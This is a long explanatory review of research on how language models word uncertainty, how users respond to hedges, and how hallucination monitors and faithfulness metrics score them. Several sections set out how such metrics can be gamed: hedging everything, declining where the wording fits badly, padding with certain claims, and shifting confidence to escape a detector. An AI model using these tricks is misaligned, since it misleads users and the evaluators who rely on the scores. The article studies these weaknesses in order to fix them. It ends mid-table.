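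The incomplete recovery is better evidence of harm. The hedged answers were all wrong, and players relied on only 9% of them, so most of the players' remaining mistakes were probably failures to trust strengthened answers that were right. A few confident errors had made Marvin's confident wording less useful even when its answers were right. The exact percentages are uncertain because each version had only 25 players and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude careless players.

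### Explanations add to the confidence

Real answers usually come with an explanation, so people can judge them by more than an opening phrase. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, each with the model's default explanation, to 122 people, who estimated the probability that each answer was right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities, which the participants did not see, had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78.

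People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63% right. Overestimates would be smaller on the easier questions that make up much of everyday use.

Another 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up in stated certainty raised their confidence in the answer. Longer explanations also raised it. The shortest versions gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words, while the longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The extra text did not help people spot errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A model can therefore sound too sure without strengtheners if it justifies a doubtful answer at length.

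Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. From the ratings they had already collected, they kept those where the wording happened to match, such as a low-confidence answer with the "not sure" wording. In these ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the default explanations. This was a simulation, since nobody used a model that worked this way, but it suggests that a few words can give users some of the information a model has about its own errors.

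### Can hedges help when they are badly placed?

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For two of the groups, the researchers added a hedge to the start of a random half of the AI's answers, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Participants could also click on the AI's sources or search the internet.

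| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Desire to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| "I'm not sure, but" on half of the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| "It's not clear, but" on half of the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | – | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by nine percentage points even though the hedges were uninformative. One reason is that the AI was wrong half of the time, so almost anything that made people trust it less was likely to help. Another is that seeing some hedges apparently made people more careful in general, even with answers that had none. The group that saw first-person hedges got 75.7% right when the AI's answer had a hedge and 73.6% when it didn't, compared with 63.9% for the group that saw no hedges.

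Hedging at random would not help users of a much more accurate AI. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered users' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, random hedging would lower users' overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. This threshold is very rough because the figures come from an exploratory analysis, but it shows why accurate models need to hedge mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

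Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much the placement of hedges matters. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks and places it. In the recordings they chose, the person could not see the AI's board, and the AI picked the right piece only 36% of the time. They asked 210 people to respond to individual moves from these recordings by accepting the move, undoing it, asking about it or giving a clearer instruction. (They describe the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues as finding no gain in accuracy, but Kim and colleagues did report a significant gain for first-person hedges.)

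The last column of the table estimates how often people made a good choice, meaning they accepted a right move or did not accept a wrong one. The estimate assumes that 36% of the moves were right.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 42% |
| Message and a description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% |
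| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67% |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 68% |

When people saw only the original messages, they accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description of the chosen piece helped them tell the two apart much better, even though the AI sounded no less confident. They could compare the description with what they had asked for. The long explanations in the trivia and exam questions gave people no such check, which may be why the explanations raised people's confidence without improving their judgment.

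Well-placed hedges helped further, almost as much as showing people the board. However, the researchers used the correct answers to place them, hedging about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. No deployed system would have those answers.

The fourth row is closer to what a product could do. Its rule added a hedge to a move if the AI's stated beliefs about which piece the person meant were spread widely enough. The rule flagged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the flagged moves were wrong, hardly more than the 64% among all moves. On the recordings used in the study, the AI's beliefs separated right from wrong moves no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.50), so the hedges were close to random.

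On the 13 right moves that this rule flagged, acceptance fell from 87% among people who saw only the description to 49% among those who also saw the hedge. On the 29 wrong moves, it fell from 57% to 41%. The larger drop is based on only 13 moves, and Poelitz and colleagues describe it without testing it. People were also judging recordings, so their choices didn't affect a real game. The finding suggests that hedges unrelated to accuracy can lead people to reject good answers.

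Near-random hedges raised accuracy in the medical experiment but not in the puzzle study, possibly because people could check the medical answers. In the first-person group, 34% of people said they had searched the internet when the answer was hedged, compared with 23% when it was not. In the puzzle study, people had nothing to look up, so they could only trust the move less.

### Do people dislike uncertainty or unhelpful advice?

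Psychologists have studied human advisors for much longer, and their results seem to conflict. In three experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), students compared two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chances that stocks would rise. The students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor to the reasonably well calibrated one, and they also thought the overconfident advisor knew more. Price and Stone call this use of confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic.

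Trusting confident advisors is sensible if their confidence comes from what they know. Under this heuristic, as Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) describe it in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, people are confident when they know they are right, and this confidence makes them persuasive. The connection between confidence and knowledge is weaker in language models because training can change how confident they sound without changing what they know.

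But people can prefer confident advisors without preferring certain advice. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated the two preferences in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People rated advisors who said they were "not sure" lower than confident ones, but did not rate advisors lower for giving a range of outcomes, stating a probability or calling one event "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between two advisors, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a summary of this research, the one exception was that people disliked it when a confident-seeming advisor added "probably".

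People also act on advice that expresses uncertainty. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who mostly predicted the results of sports games and earned bonuses for accuracy. After making a prediction, participants saw a forecast, usually from a statistical model. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people followed the forecast more often when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

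One possible reason is that a range helps people judge their own guesses. Someone who predicted 70 points learns that this is unlikely according to the model's forecast, which the best guess alone would not show. "I'm not sure" doesn't help in this way, because it lowers confidence in the advice without giving the listener an alternative.

For the question about Euler's move, the equivalent of a range would be "1741, or possibly 1740", or "about a 70% chance that it was 1741". These answers express as much doubt as "I think it was 1741, but I'm not sure", but are more specific about it. A monitor that penalized all three answers equally would discourage forms of uncertainty that people are happy to accept. However, the sports forecasts were about future events, and people may expect more certainty from an AI about a date in a biography.

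The medical experiment supports the same conclusion. People were less willing to use the system when it said "I'm not sure, but", which attributes the doubt to the system, but not when it said "It's not clear, but", which attributes the doubt to the evidence. Only the first-person wording significantly improved accuracy. The difference in accuracy between the two wordings could be due to chance, but a company that chose the more popular one might lose some of the protection.

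### What changes when people learn who was right?

The confidence heuristic works best for advisors whose errors remain hidden. In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) had people choose between two witnesses to a car accident. When people could see how well each witness's confidence matched the facts, they found the witness who had been confident only with good reason more credible. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices.

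*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) extended this to advice with money at stake. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs, with help from an advisor whose confidence averaged either 95% or 30%. When participants learned the true weights after each of the first five photographs, they rated confident advisors who had been wrong low on credibility. In a further study, where feedback was either unavailable or cost money, confident advisors were influential whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying information about an advisor's record when the advisor was more confident.

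Chatbot users are often in the second situation. A person who asks when Euler moved to Berlin usually doesn't know the answer and may never find out that the chatbot got it wrong. Confident wording also makes users less likely to check, so errors can go unnoticed. When errors do come to light, as when generated code fails to run, false confidence should do more damage to users' trust in a model. In the trivia game, players who had seen a few confident errors still underused good answers many rounds later, which suggests that this damage can last.

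### What a product test would reward

Suppose a company tests two versions of an assistant, one with first-person hedges and one without, and gets the same results as the medical experiment. Users would be more willing to reuse the version without hedges (3.25 against 2.91 out of 5), but they would get more answers right with the hedged version (72.8% against 63.9%). The company could measure willingness to return with a survey or by counting visits, but it could measure the gain in accuracy only if it knew the correct answers to its users' questions. A team that relied on the easier measure would remove the hedges, and its users would get fewer answers right.

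Real tests might not come out this way. The participants used a system that was wrong half of the time, for about 20 minutes, and reported what they intended to do rather than actually returning or leaving. They rated the system about equally trustworthy without hedges (3.90) and with them (3.86). Over several months, users might notice and resent confident errors. A short test would record their immediate dislike of "I'm not sure" but not this later resentment.

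Yona and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, argue that companies are often unwilling to accept the "utility tax" of withholding right answers to avoid wrong ones, and so release models that tend to answer rather than abstain. Their evidence is a plot of results from SimpleQA Verified. Most of the leading models in the plot answered nearly every question and made many errors, while the models that were more reliable when they answered refused far more often. The researchers estimate that the tax would fall below 5% only if a model's confidence had an AUROC of at least 0.95, far above published results on factual questions.

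The plot shows how released models behave but not why companies chose that behavior. Product teams may have asked for more answers, but training on right-or-wrong benchmarks would produce the same pattern, and so would reward models that reproduce human raters' mild dislike of hedges. A company that rejects the utility tax might still accept hedged answers such as "1741, or possibly 1740".

Newer models also rarely express doubt unprompted. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the puzzle instructions with images of the board, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of them, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Each model gave generic hedges less than 1% of the time. Here too, the cause of the behavior isn't public. Showing that product decisions were responsible would require the satisfaction surveys, retention figures and rater instructions that a company used to choose between versions,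 along with the versions it rejected. Published user studies show which responses might score well on such measures, but not how much weight a company gave those measures.

### Fewer caveats or less information?

A company can have good reasons to cut caveats. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, and 100 are wrong. Every answer ends with "AI can make mistakes, so check important information." Eighty of the answers also contain "I'm not sure", and 40 of those are wrong.

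Removing the boilerplate closing line doesn't make it harder for users to tell which answers to check, but removing "I'm not sure" does. Half of the answers with that phrase are wrong, compared with 60 of the other 920, or 6.5%. Without it, all 1,000 answers would look equally reliable to a user.

A company could describe either change in a release note as "fewer caveats" or "more direct answers". Counting the removed caveats wouldn't distinguish the changes either, and would make the harmless one look far bigger because it removes 1,000 caveats while the other removes 80. Outsiders could tell them apart only if they knew how often answers with and without each phrase were wrong before the company removed it. Similarly, a guideline can consistently require a model to avoid needless caveats and admit real doubt, but its effect depends on how raters and automatic graders decide which caveats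 are needless.

Some caveats are useful even though they don't express doubt. In "The ferry runs every day, except in winter", the exception is part of the claim, and a model that dropped it to sound more direct would state something false. "Ask your doctor before changing the dose" doesn't indicate whether the preceding answer is right, but it may still prevent harm.

Cutting boilerplate disclaimers might make honest hedges more effective. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people in the two hedging groups thought it had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few gave reasons unrelated to the particular answer, such as avoiding liability or following a rule against medical advice. People who regularly see disclaimers on answers that turn out to be right could come to assume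 that every hedge has a reason like these, and stop checking the answers a model is unsure about.

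## How can a monitor tell an honest hedge from an empty one?

There is a good case for penalizing hedges. A model that puts "I think" in front of every answer doesn't help users decide which ones to check. If the monitor also doesn't penalize hedged errors, the model can use the phrase to avoid blame for wrong answers without losing any credit for right ones. People also hedge to protect themselves, and image-captioning models trained with a hallucination penalty can learn to put "possibly" before doubtful objects.

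A hedge may also be imitation. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes earlier experiments suggesting that models' stated confidence mimics the language of their training text and doesn't reflect real uncertainty. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. This would seem to work on average, because models make more mistakes about rare things. But the model would hedge on an obscure fact even when its uncertainty is low, and would leave out the hedge on a familiar fact even when its uncertainty is high. A tester could detect the shortcut by comparing questions about equally rare things and checking whether the hedged answers are still wrong more often than the unhedged ones.

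Some evidence suggests that models' statements of confidence are not pure imitation. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models rated their confidence on a ten-level scale. The ratings helped predict when the models would abstain, even after the analysis controlled for a separate, calibrated measure of confidence. The two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, and the ratings were worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But the models gave these ratings on request, so an unprompted "I think" could still be a habit of style.

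To tell an honest hedge from an empty one, a monitor needs evidence beyond the wording, either about how often such answers are wrong or about how confident the model is in them. The sentence "I think he moved in 1741" doesn't show whether the model was unsure, so a flat penalty on hedging can't distinguish the two.

### Counting only confident errors

Yona and colleagues propose counting an error as a hallucination only if the model states it without appropriate qualification. Their argument starts from a problem they call the discrimination gap, in which confidence is well calibrated but separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. To avoid the 40 errors by abstaining, it has to withhold all 100, including the 60 right ones.

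In their simulation, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers. The simulation gives each of 25,000 answers a random confidence score. Right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, but the scores overlap enough that the AUROC is only 0.71. The simulation then adjusts the scores until they are almost perfectly calibrated, so poor calibration can't explain the loss, and withholds every answer below a confidence cutoff.

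The 5% is a share of all questions, not of the answers given. Out of 100 questions, the model now answers 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly and withholds 59, so 12% of the answers that users see are still wrong. To get that figure down to 5% with the same score distributions, the model would have to withhold about 97% of its right answers. (This result depends heavily on the shape of the simulated scores near 100%, so it is less reliable than the 52%.)

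With the same cutoff, the model can hedge the 59 doubtful answers instead of withholding them. The table compares this policy with others, per 100 questions.

| Policy | Plain, right | Plain, wrong | Hedged, right | Hedged, wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything plainly | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold answers below the cutoff | 36 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 59 |
| Hedge answers below the cutoff | 36 | 5 | 39 | 20 | 0 |
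| Hedge 59 answers at random | 31 | 10 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| Hedge everything | 0 | 0 | 75 | 25 | 0 |

If only confident errors count as hallucinations, hedging answers below the cutoff reduces hallucinations from 25 to 5, just as withholding those answers does, but users still get all 75 right answers. Yona and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between trust and usefulness disappears.

### A fair count or a loophole?

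As the last row of the table shows, the rate of confident errors can be exploited if it is the only published score. A model that hedges everything makes no confident errors, so it gets the best possible score. Even random hedging cuts the count from 25 to 10 without giving users any information.

Yona and colleagues anticipate this problem, saying that uniform hedging provides no signal. They require each hedge to match the model's confidence in that particular answer, and with that condition the definition is reasonable. In the third row, 34% of the hedged answers are wrong and only 12% of the plain ones, so a reader can learn something from the hedge. With random hedging, both figures are 25%. A developer could make the loophole visible by reporting how many wrong answers were stated plainly and how many right answers were hedged. Lower is better for both. Hedging below the cutoff gives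 5 and 39, while random hedging gives 10 and 44. Hedging everything gives 0 and 75, so readers could spot it from the high number of right answers that were hedged.

The proposal goes too far if it treats a hedged error as no error. In their review of the linguistics, Terranova and colleagues cite Fraser's view that hedges let a speaker show a modulated degree of commitment to a claim. "I think he moved in 1740" still commits the speaker to something, and if the date is wrong, a user who copies it into an essay will be wrong too. The Brier score handles this better because it penalizes an error less when it is stated with less confidence, but still penalizes it.

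The definition does still count the "honest mistakes" that a model makes with full confidence, which Yona and colleagues think only more knowledge can fix. Some of the trade-off also remains, because users trust hedged answers less. In the medical experiment with uninformative hedges, a hedge slightly lowered people's accuracy when the AI was right. The 39 hedged right answers in the table are therefore more useful than 39 withheld ones, but probably less useful than 39 plain ones.

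### Is the discrimination gap permanent?

Yona and colleagues consider the objection that models may contain better information about truth than current methods extract, in which case researchers should build better probes instead of settling for hedges. They reply that this assumes a general representation of truth covering even the rarest facts, and that existing probes generalize poorly. A model also can't report an error that it doesn't represent internally, and Yona and colleagues cite a study in which training taught models to confess deliberate violations of safety rules but not hallucinations.

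The measurements behind the gap are mostly from older models. They include an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, a best result of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies. More recently, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong on Artificial Analysis' factual test, which looks much closer to the region that Yona and colleagues found empty in their plot of 2025 models. This doesn't refute them, because it doesn't show how many of the withheld answers would have been right, but it makes the gap look more like a current limit than a fixed one.

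Another objection is that users prefer confident answers. Yona and colleagues reply that hedging can be local: a response can mark one date or one line of code as uncertain and leave the rest unhedged. This fits the finding that people dislike "I'm not sure" more than specific statements of uncertainty. Yona and colleagues also address the worry that work on hedging would divert effort from making models more knowledgeable. They argue that companies already have strong reasons to add knowledge, and that a model needs some way to handle the questions it still can't answer.

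Faithful hedging may well be more attainable than detecting errors, as Yona and colleagues argue, but its usefulness to users still depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If that confidence has an AUROC of 0.71, even perfectly faithful hedges can't separate them any better.

### Scoring each hedge against the model's confidence

The faithfulness score that Yona and colleagues introduced in 2024 penalizes both empty hedges and missing ones. For a response with several claims, the score is 1 minus the average gap between how sure each claim sounds and how consistently the model makes it.

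In the response "Euler was a mathematician. I think he moved to Berlin in 1741," the model's confidence in the first claim is 100% and it states the claim plainly, so the gap is zero. Suppose readers take "I think" to mean 60%. If the model's confidence in 1741 is 70%, the second gap is 0.1 and the response scores 0.95. Dropping "I think" widens that gap to 0.3 and lowers the score to 0.85. But if every sample gives 1741, the model's confidence is 100%, so the hedged response scores 0.80 and the plain one 1.0. The hedge raises the score when the model is unsure and lowers it when the model is sure, whereas a flat penalty would lower it in both cases.

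An average over a whole dataset would mostly reflect how hard the questions are. A model that never hedges and has an average confidence of 0.9 would score 0.9. Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) avoids this by sorting answers into ten confidence bins and giving each bin equal weight, which lowers the same model's score to 0.5.

In *MetaFaith*, models scored close to 0.5 or lower without a prompt to express uncertainty. Prompts raised the score by up to 0.2, but different models needed different prompts, and the models' wording still correlated only weakly with their confidence.

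There are several ways to game the score:

- **Constant hedging.** Wording every answer as an even bet earns 0.75, as noted earlier. Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the baseline for wording chosen at random, but decisiveness spread evenly from 0 to 1 would average 0.67.
- **Declining to answer.** The score leaves out questions that the model doesn't answer. In the 2024 tests, that share rose from 1% with the standard prompt to 10% with a prompt asking for hedges. A model could decline exactly where its wording would fit badly.
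- **Padding.** The score for a response is an average over its claims. In the example, the unhedged date leaves a gap of 0.3. If the response made nine claims that were certain and plain alongside it, the score would be 0.97.
- **Changing the confidence.** As with RLHF, training can make plain statements look more faithful just by making the model repeat its answers more consistently.

Other measurements would reveal most of these. Constant hedging produces no correlation between wording and confidence, and padding and refusals are easy to count. The last is harder to catch because it changes the confidence that the wording is compared with, so a developer would also need to check that confidence against whether the model's answers are correct.

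Sampling also can't show whether a model's answers vary because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because the question is ambiguous. Yona and colleagues point out that these cases call for different hedges, such as "I do not recall X" and "It depends on what you meant by X". A single confidence number wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

### Looking for a mismatch

A monitor can also look for confident wording combined with high uncertainty about the answer, which is a warning sign of an error. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that replies "It's Bournemouth!" when asked for the 29th largest city in England, although its answers vary when it is asked again.

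The detector measures uncertainty in wording and uncertainty in meaning separately. An LLM judge scores how doubtful the sampled answers sound, and the detector calculates their semantic entropy, which is high when the answers disagree in meaning. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) then combines the two measures to predict whether the answer is a hallucination. Probes can also estimate both measures from the language model's internal activity on the question.

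Ji and colleagues tested three small open models on three sets of questions. Adding the wording measure to semantic uncertainty improved the AUROC in all nine combinations, by 0.005 to 0.22, with a median of about 0.045. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, it rose only from 0.792 to 0.797. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5 7B on PopQA, from 0.53 to 0.75, but the wording measure alone did just as well there (0.76), so the mismatch between the two measures added nothing. Qwen also refused 37% of those questions. If refusals counted as non-hallucinations, as they did for the comparison methods, the detector may have partly learned to predict refusals instead of confident errors.

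A model trained against this detector could escape detection by hedging more or giving more consistent answers, without being right more often. A detector that used the model's internal activity instead of its text wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since training can change that activity too.

Ji and colleagues also used the mismatch between semantic and verbal uncertainty to adjust how sure answers sound. They found a direction in each language model's internal activity that controls hedging, using an averaging technique similar to the one Fein and colleagues applied to reward models. Adding this direction made the model sound less sure, and subtracting it did the opposite. When the detector flagged an answer, they added the direction in proportion to the mismatch, so "It's Bournemouth!" could become "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth?" The method never subtracts the direction, so it can add missing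 hedges but can't remove empty ones.

Confident hallucinations fell by about 30% on average. The table shows what happened to all answers, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Model | Confident errors, before → after | All errors, before → after | Right answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
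| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Across the four models, slightly more than half of the fall in confident errors came from the models giving fewer wrong answers as they refused more often. The rest came from errors that the models still made but now hedged. The steering therefore worked partly by making the models abstain. It also removed some right answers, which Ji and colleagues attribute to noise in the measure of semantic uncertainty. For example, sampled answers can appear to disagree because they add different background details.

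The steering made Mistral sound more doubtful mainly when it was wrong. On the judge's scale from 0 to 1, its verbal uncertainty rose from 0.20 to 0.50 for incorrect responses and only from 0.06 to 0.10 for correct ones, although the increase in refusals may account for some of this. A control test, in which Ji and colleagues disturbed Llama 3.1 8B's activity in random directions at the same strength, gave more mixed results. On real search queries, random changes cut confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the hedging direction cut them to 26.2%. On trivia questions, random changes produced most of the effect, cutting confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the hedging direction.

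The count of confident errors also depends on a threshold for what sounds confident. A system optimized to lower this count could make each answer just doubtful enough to fall below the threshold. Steering requires access to a model's internal activity, so a company that uses another firm's closed model couldn't apply it.

### Rewriting answers with calibrated hedges

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* needs no access to the model's weights for most of its steps. It leaves the model alone and rewrites its answers:

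1. The system samples 20 answers, groups them by meaning, and takes one from the largest group.
2. It estimates confidence from the wording, from token probabilities, or from the share of samples in that group.
3. It corrects this estimate with a curve fitted to questions whose right answers are known. If the model is right only 70% of the time when 90% of samples agree, the curve turns 90% into 70%.
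4. It looks up the hedges that readers would interpret as closest to the corrected value, and another language model rewrites the answer using them.

The developers fitted the curve on 30% of each dataset and tested the system on the rest, with five open models. When confidence came from agreement among samples, rewriting the answers lowered their calibration error by 45 to 59%, depending on the dataset. The rewritten answers followed the corrected confidence much more closely than answers from a system that gave the rewriting model the numbers but no list of hedges.

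Liu and Cohan found that a model's "probably" goes with different levels of confidence on different tasks. Choosing hedges from a fixed list avoids this problem. But the same three small language models rated the hedges on the list and judged the final answers. A comparison with human ratings reasonably supports using these models, though some of the improvement could still be specific to how they interpret hedges.

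A more basic limit of the correction curve is that it can't improve discrimination, because it changes confidence levels but not the ranking of answers. If the original estimate contained no information, the best curve would assign every answer the model's average accuracy. The system would then hedge every answer to the same degree, and its hedges would be calibrated but empty because they wouldn't show which answers were more likely to be right.

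The paper also introduces a measure called Faithfulness Divergence, which has a different meaning from Yona and colleagues' faithfulness. It asks how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right. The system represents readers' confidence as a Beta distribution, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its average is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and $\alpha+\beta$ is larger when readers agree more. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

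$$\text{FD} = (\alpha+\beta)\cdot \text{KL}\bigl(\text{Beta}(\alpha+y,\ \beta+1-y)\,\|\,\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)\bigr),$$

where KL measures how far learning the outcome moves the distribution. With $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = 2$, readers are 80% confident on average. The divergence is then 0.12 if the answer is right and 1.80 if it is wrong.

A lower divergence is better, but this measure favors wording that conveys too much doubt. Suppose answers are right 80% of the time. If the wording conveys 80%, the average divergence is $0.8 \times 0.12 + 0.2 \times 1.80 \approx 0.46$. If it conveys only 70%, with the same agreement among readers, the average is 0.38. When readers mostly agree, the average is lowest when the wording conveys odds equal to the square root of the true odds. Here the true odds are 4 to 1, so the best-scoring wording conveys 2 to 1, or 67%.

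This may help explain why, when the developers tested the system on MMLU, a curve fitted to a different dataset, SQuAD 2.0, reduced the divergence more than MMLU's own curve did (44% against 22%) but reduced the calibration error less (30% against 50%). The paper attributes such cases to weak miscalibration in the target dataset, but a curve that added too much doubt would produce the same pattern.

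Ambiguous wording also lowers the divergence. If readers are still 80% confident on average but disagree widely ($\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.2$), the penalty for an error halves to 0.90, and the small penalty for a right answer falls too. A model trained on this measure alone could benefit from hedges that readers interpret differently.

### Training models to hedge faithfully

Examples of good hedging are harder to write than examples of good answers, because the right hedge depends on what the model knows. An example that trains a model to say "I don't know" about something it does know teaches it false doubt. Yona and colleagues call this a bootstrapping paradox, because the examples are fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training.

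*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its training labels from the model itself. The method samples many answers to a question, measures how often each claim recurs, and converts that frequency to a hedge using a table based on how people interpret probability words. It then fine-tunes the model on its own answers with these hedges added. This is meant to change the model's wording but not how often it makes each claim.

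Liu and colleagues train models to state faithful percentages, and a separate step then adds the hedges. They use reinforcement learning so that the target can change as the model does. The model writes a confidence $c$ after each sentence, and a judge compares the sentence with other samples to estimate the intrinsic confidence $g$. The main reward is the average of $1-(c-g)^2$, with a weight of 12. The rewards for getting the answer right and for matching the stated confidence to the truth have weights of 1 each, and the model gets further points for following the format.

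They add what they call metacognitive feedback. The model predicts what share of its confidence statements are faithful, meaning within 0.10 of the estimate. If $F$ is the true share and $\hat F$ the prediction, then

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2.$$

When an answer is more faithful than its group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by $1+Z$, where $Z$ is higher when the model's prediction is closer to the true share. If the true share is 0.8, a prediction of 0.6 gives a multiplier of 1.96, and a prediction of 0 gives 1.36. Accurate self-assessment therefore strengthens the learning signal from faithful answers, but it can't make up for an answer being unfaithful.

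The models trained on 2,000 questions about people and works, and Liu and colleagues tested them on ten datasets. The table shows averages on cMFG\*, a revised version of cMFG.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own hedged answers | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the feedback | 0.77 | 0.51 |
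| Reinforcement learning with the feedback | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, with percentages rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With a similar prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61. Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen, so the models did not become faithful by answering worse. Fine-tuning on hedged answers lowered Qwen's accuracy to 38%. Human raters found the rewritten hedges more natural than the fine-tuned model's in 98% of comparisons and more helpful in 95%.

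The revised score fixes a flaw in the original. If a model's confidence is always between 0.6 and 1.0, six of the original ten bins are empty, and filling them with 0.5 would limit even a perfectly faithful model to 0.70. The revised score covers only the range the model uses, so a perfectly faithful model gets 1.0. But when that range is narrow, constant hedging also scores higher. If the same model expressed 80% confidence in every answer, it would get about 0.90. Even over the full range from 0 to 1, always expressing 50% confidence gets 0.75, more than the prompted frontier models. Only reinforcement learning produced averages above that level.

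The reward allows another shortcut, because a model can match its words to its confidence by changing either one. Suppose it is right half of the time. If it gives each answer in half of its samples and states 50%, it scores 13.25 points on average, leaving out the format points. If it gives the same answer to a question every time and states 100%, it scores 13. Expressing honest doubt therefore adds only a quarter of a point, all of it from the term that checks confidence against the truth.

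The models don't seem to have taken this shortcut. If Qwen had become certain of everything, its Brier score would have been about 0.43, the share of questions it got wrong. Its actual score was 0.19, down from 0.31 before training. Llama's was 0.26, better than before training (0.33) but worse than with ordinary reinforcement learning (0.20). So the feedback made Llama's statements more faithful to its confidence, but that confidence predicted whether its answers were right less well than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning.

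The linguistic scores also have a weakness, because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrote the percentages as hedges and judged how decisive the results sounded. This makes agreement between the two steps less convincing, although the human ratings suggest that the hedges were at least readable.

### An illustrative audit

A developer can extend EMBER's method to check any existing monitor without retraining a model. The procedure below is an illustration with invented numbers.

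A test can start with 20 answers known to be right and 20 known to be wrong, each in a plain and a hedged version. Some pairs should come from adding a hedge to a plain answer and others from removing the hedge from a naturally hedged one, because added hedges may sound artificial. The rewriting prompt that Liu and colleagues use is a good starting point. It has the model remove any existing hedge, insert one from a list, and leave every factual claim unchanged. A person should still check the pairs. The list should exclude phrases such as "I cannot provide an answer", since a monitor could reasonably treat them as refusals. A third version with a neutral phrase of the same length as the hedge, such as "As for the year", can help show whether any extra words affect the score.

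Then run the monitor and count how many answers it flags as hallucinations. Four monitors might give these results:

| Monitor | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| B | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| C | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
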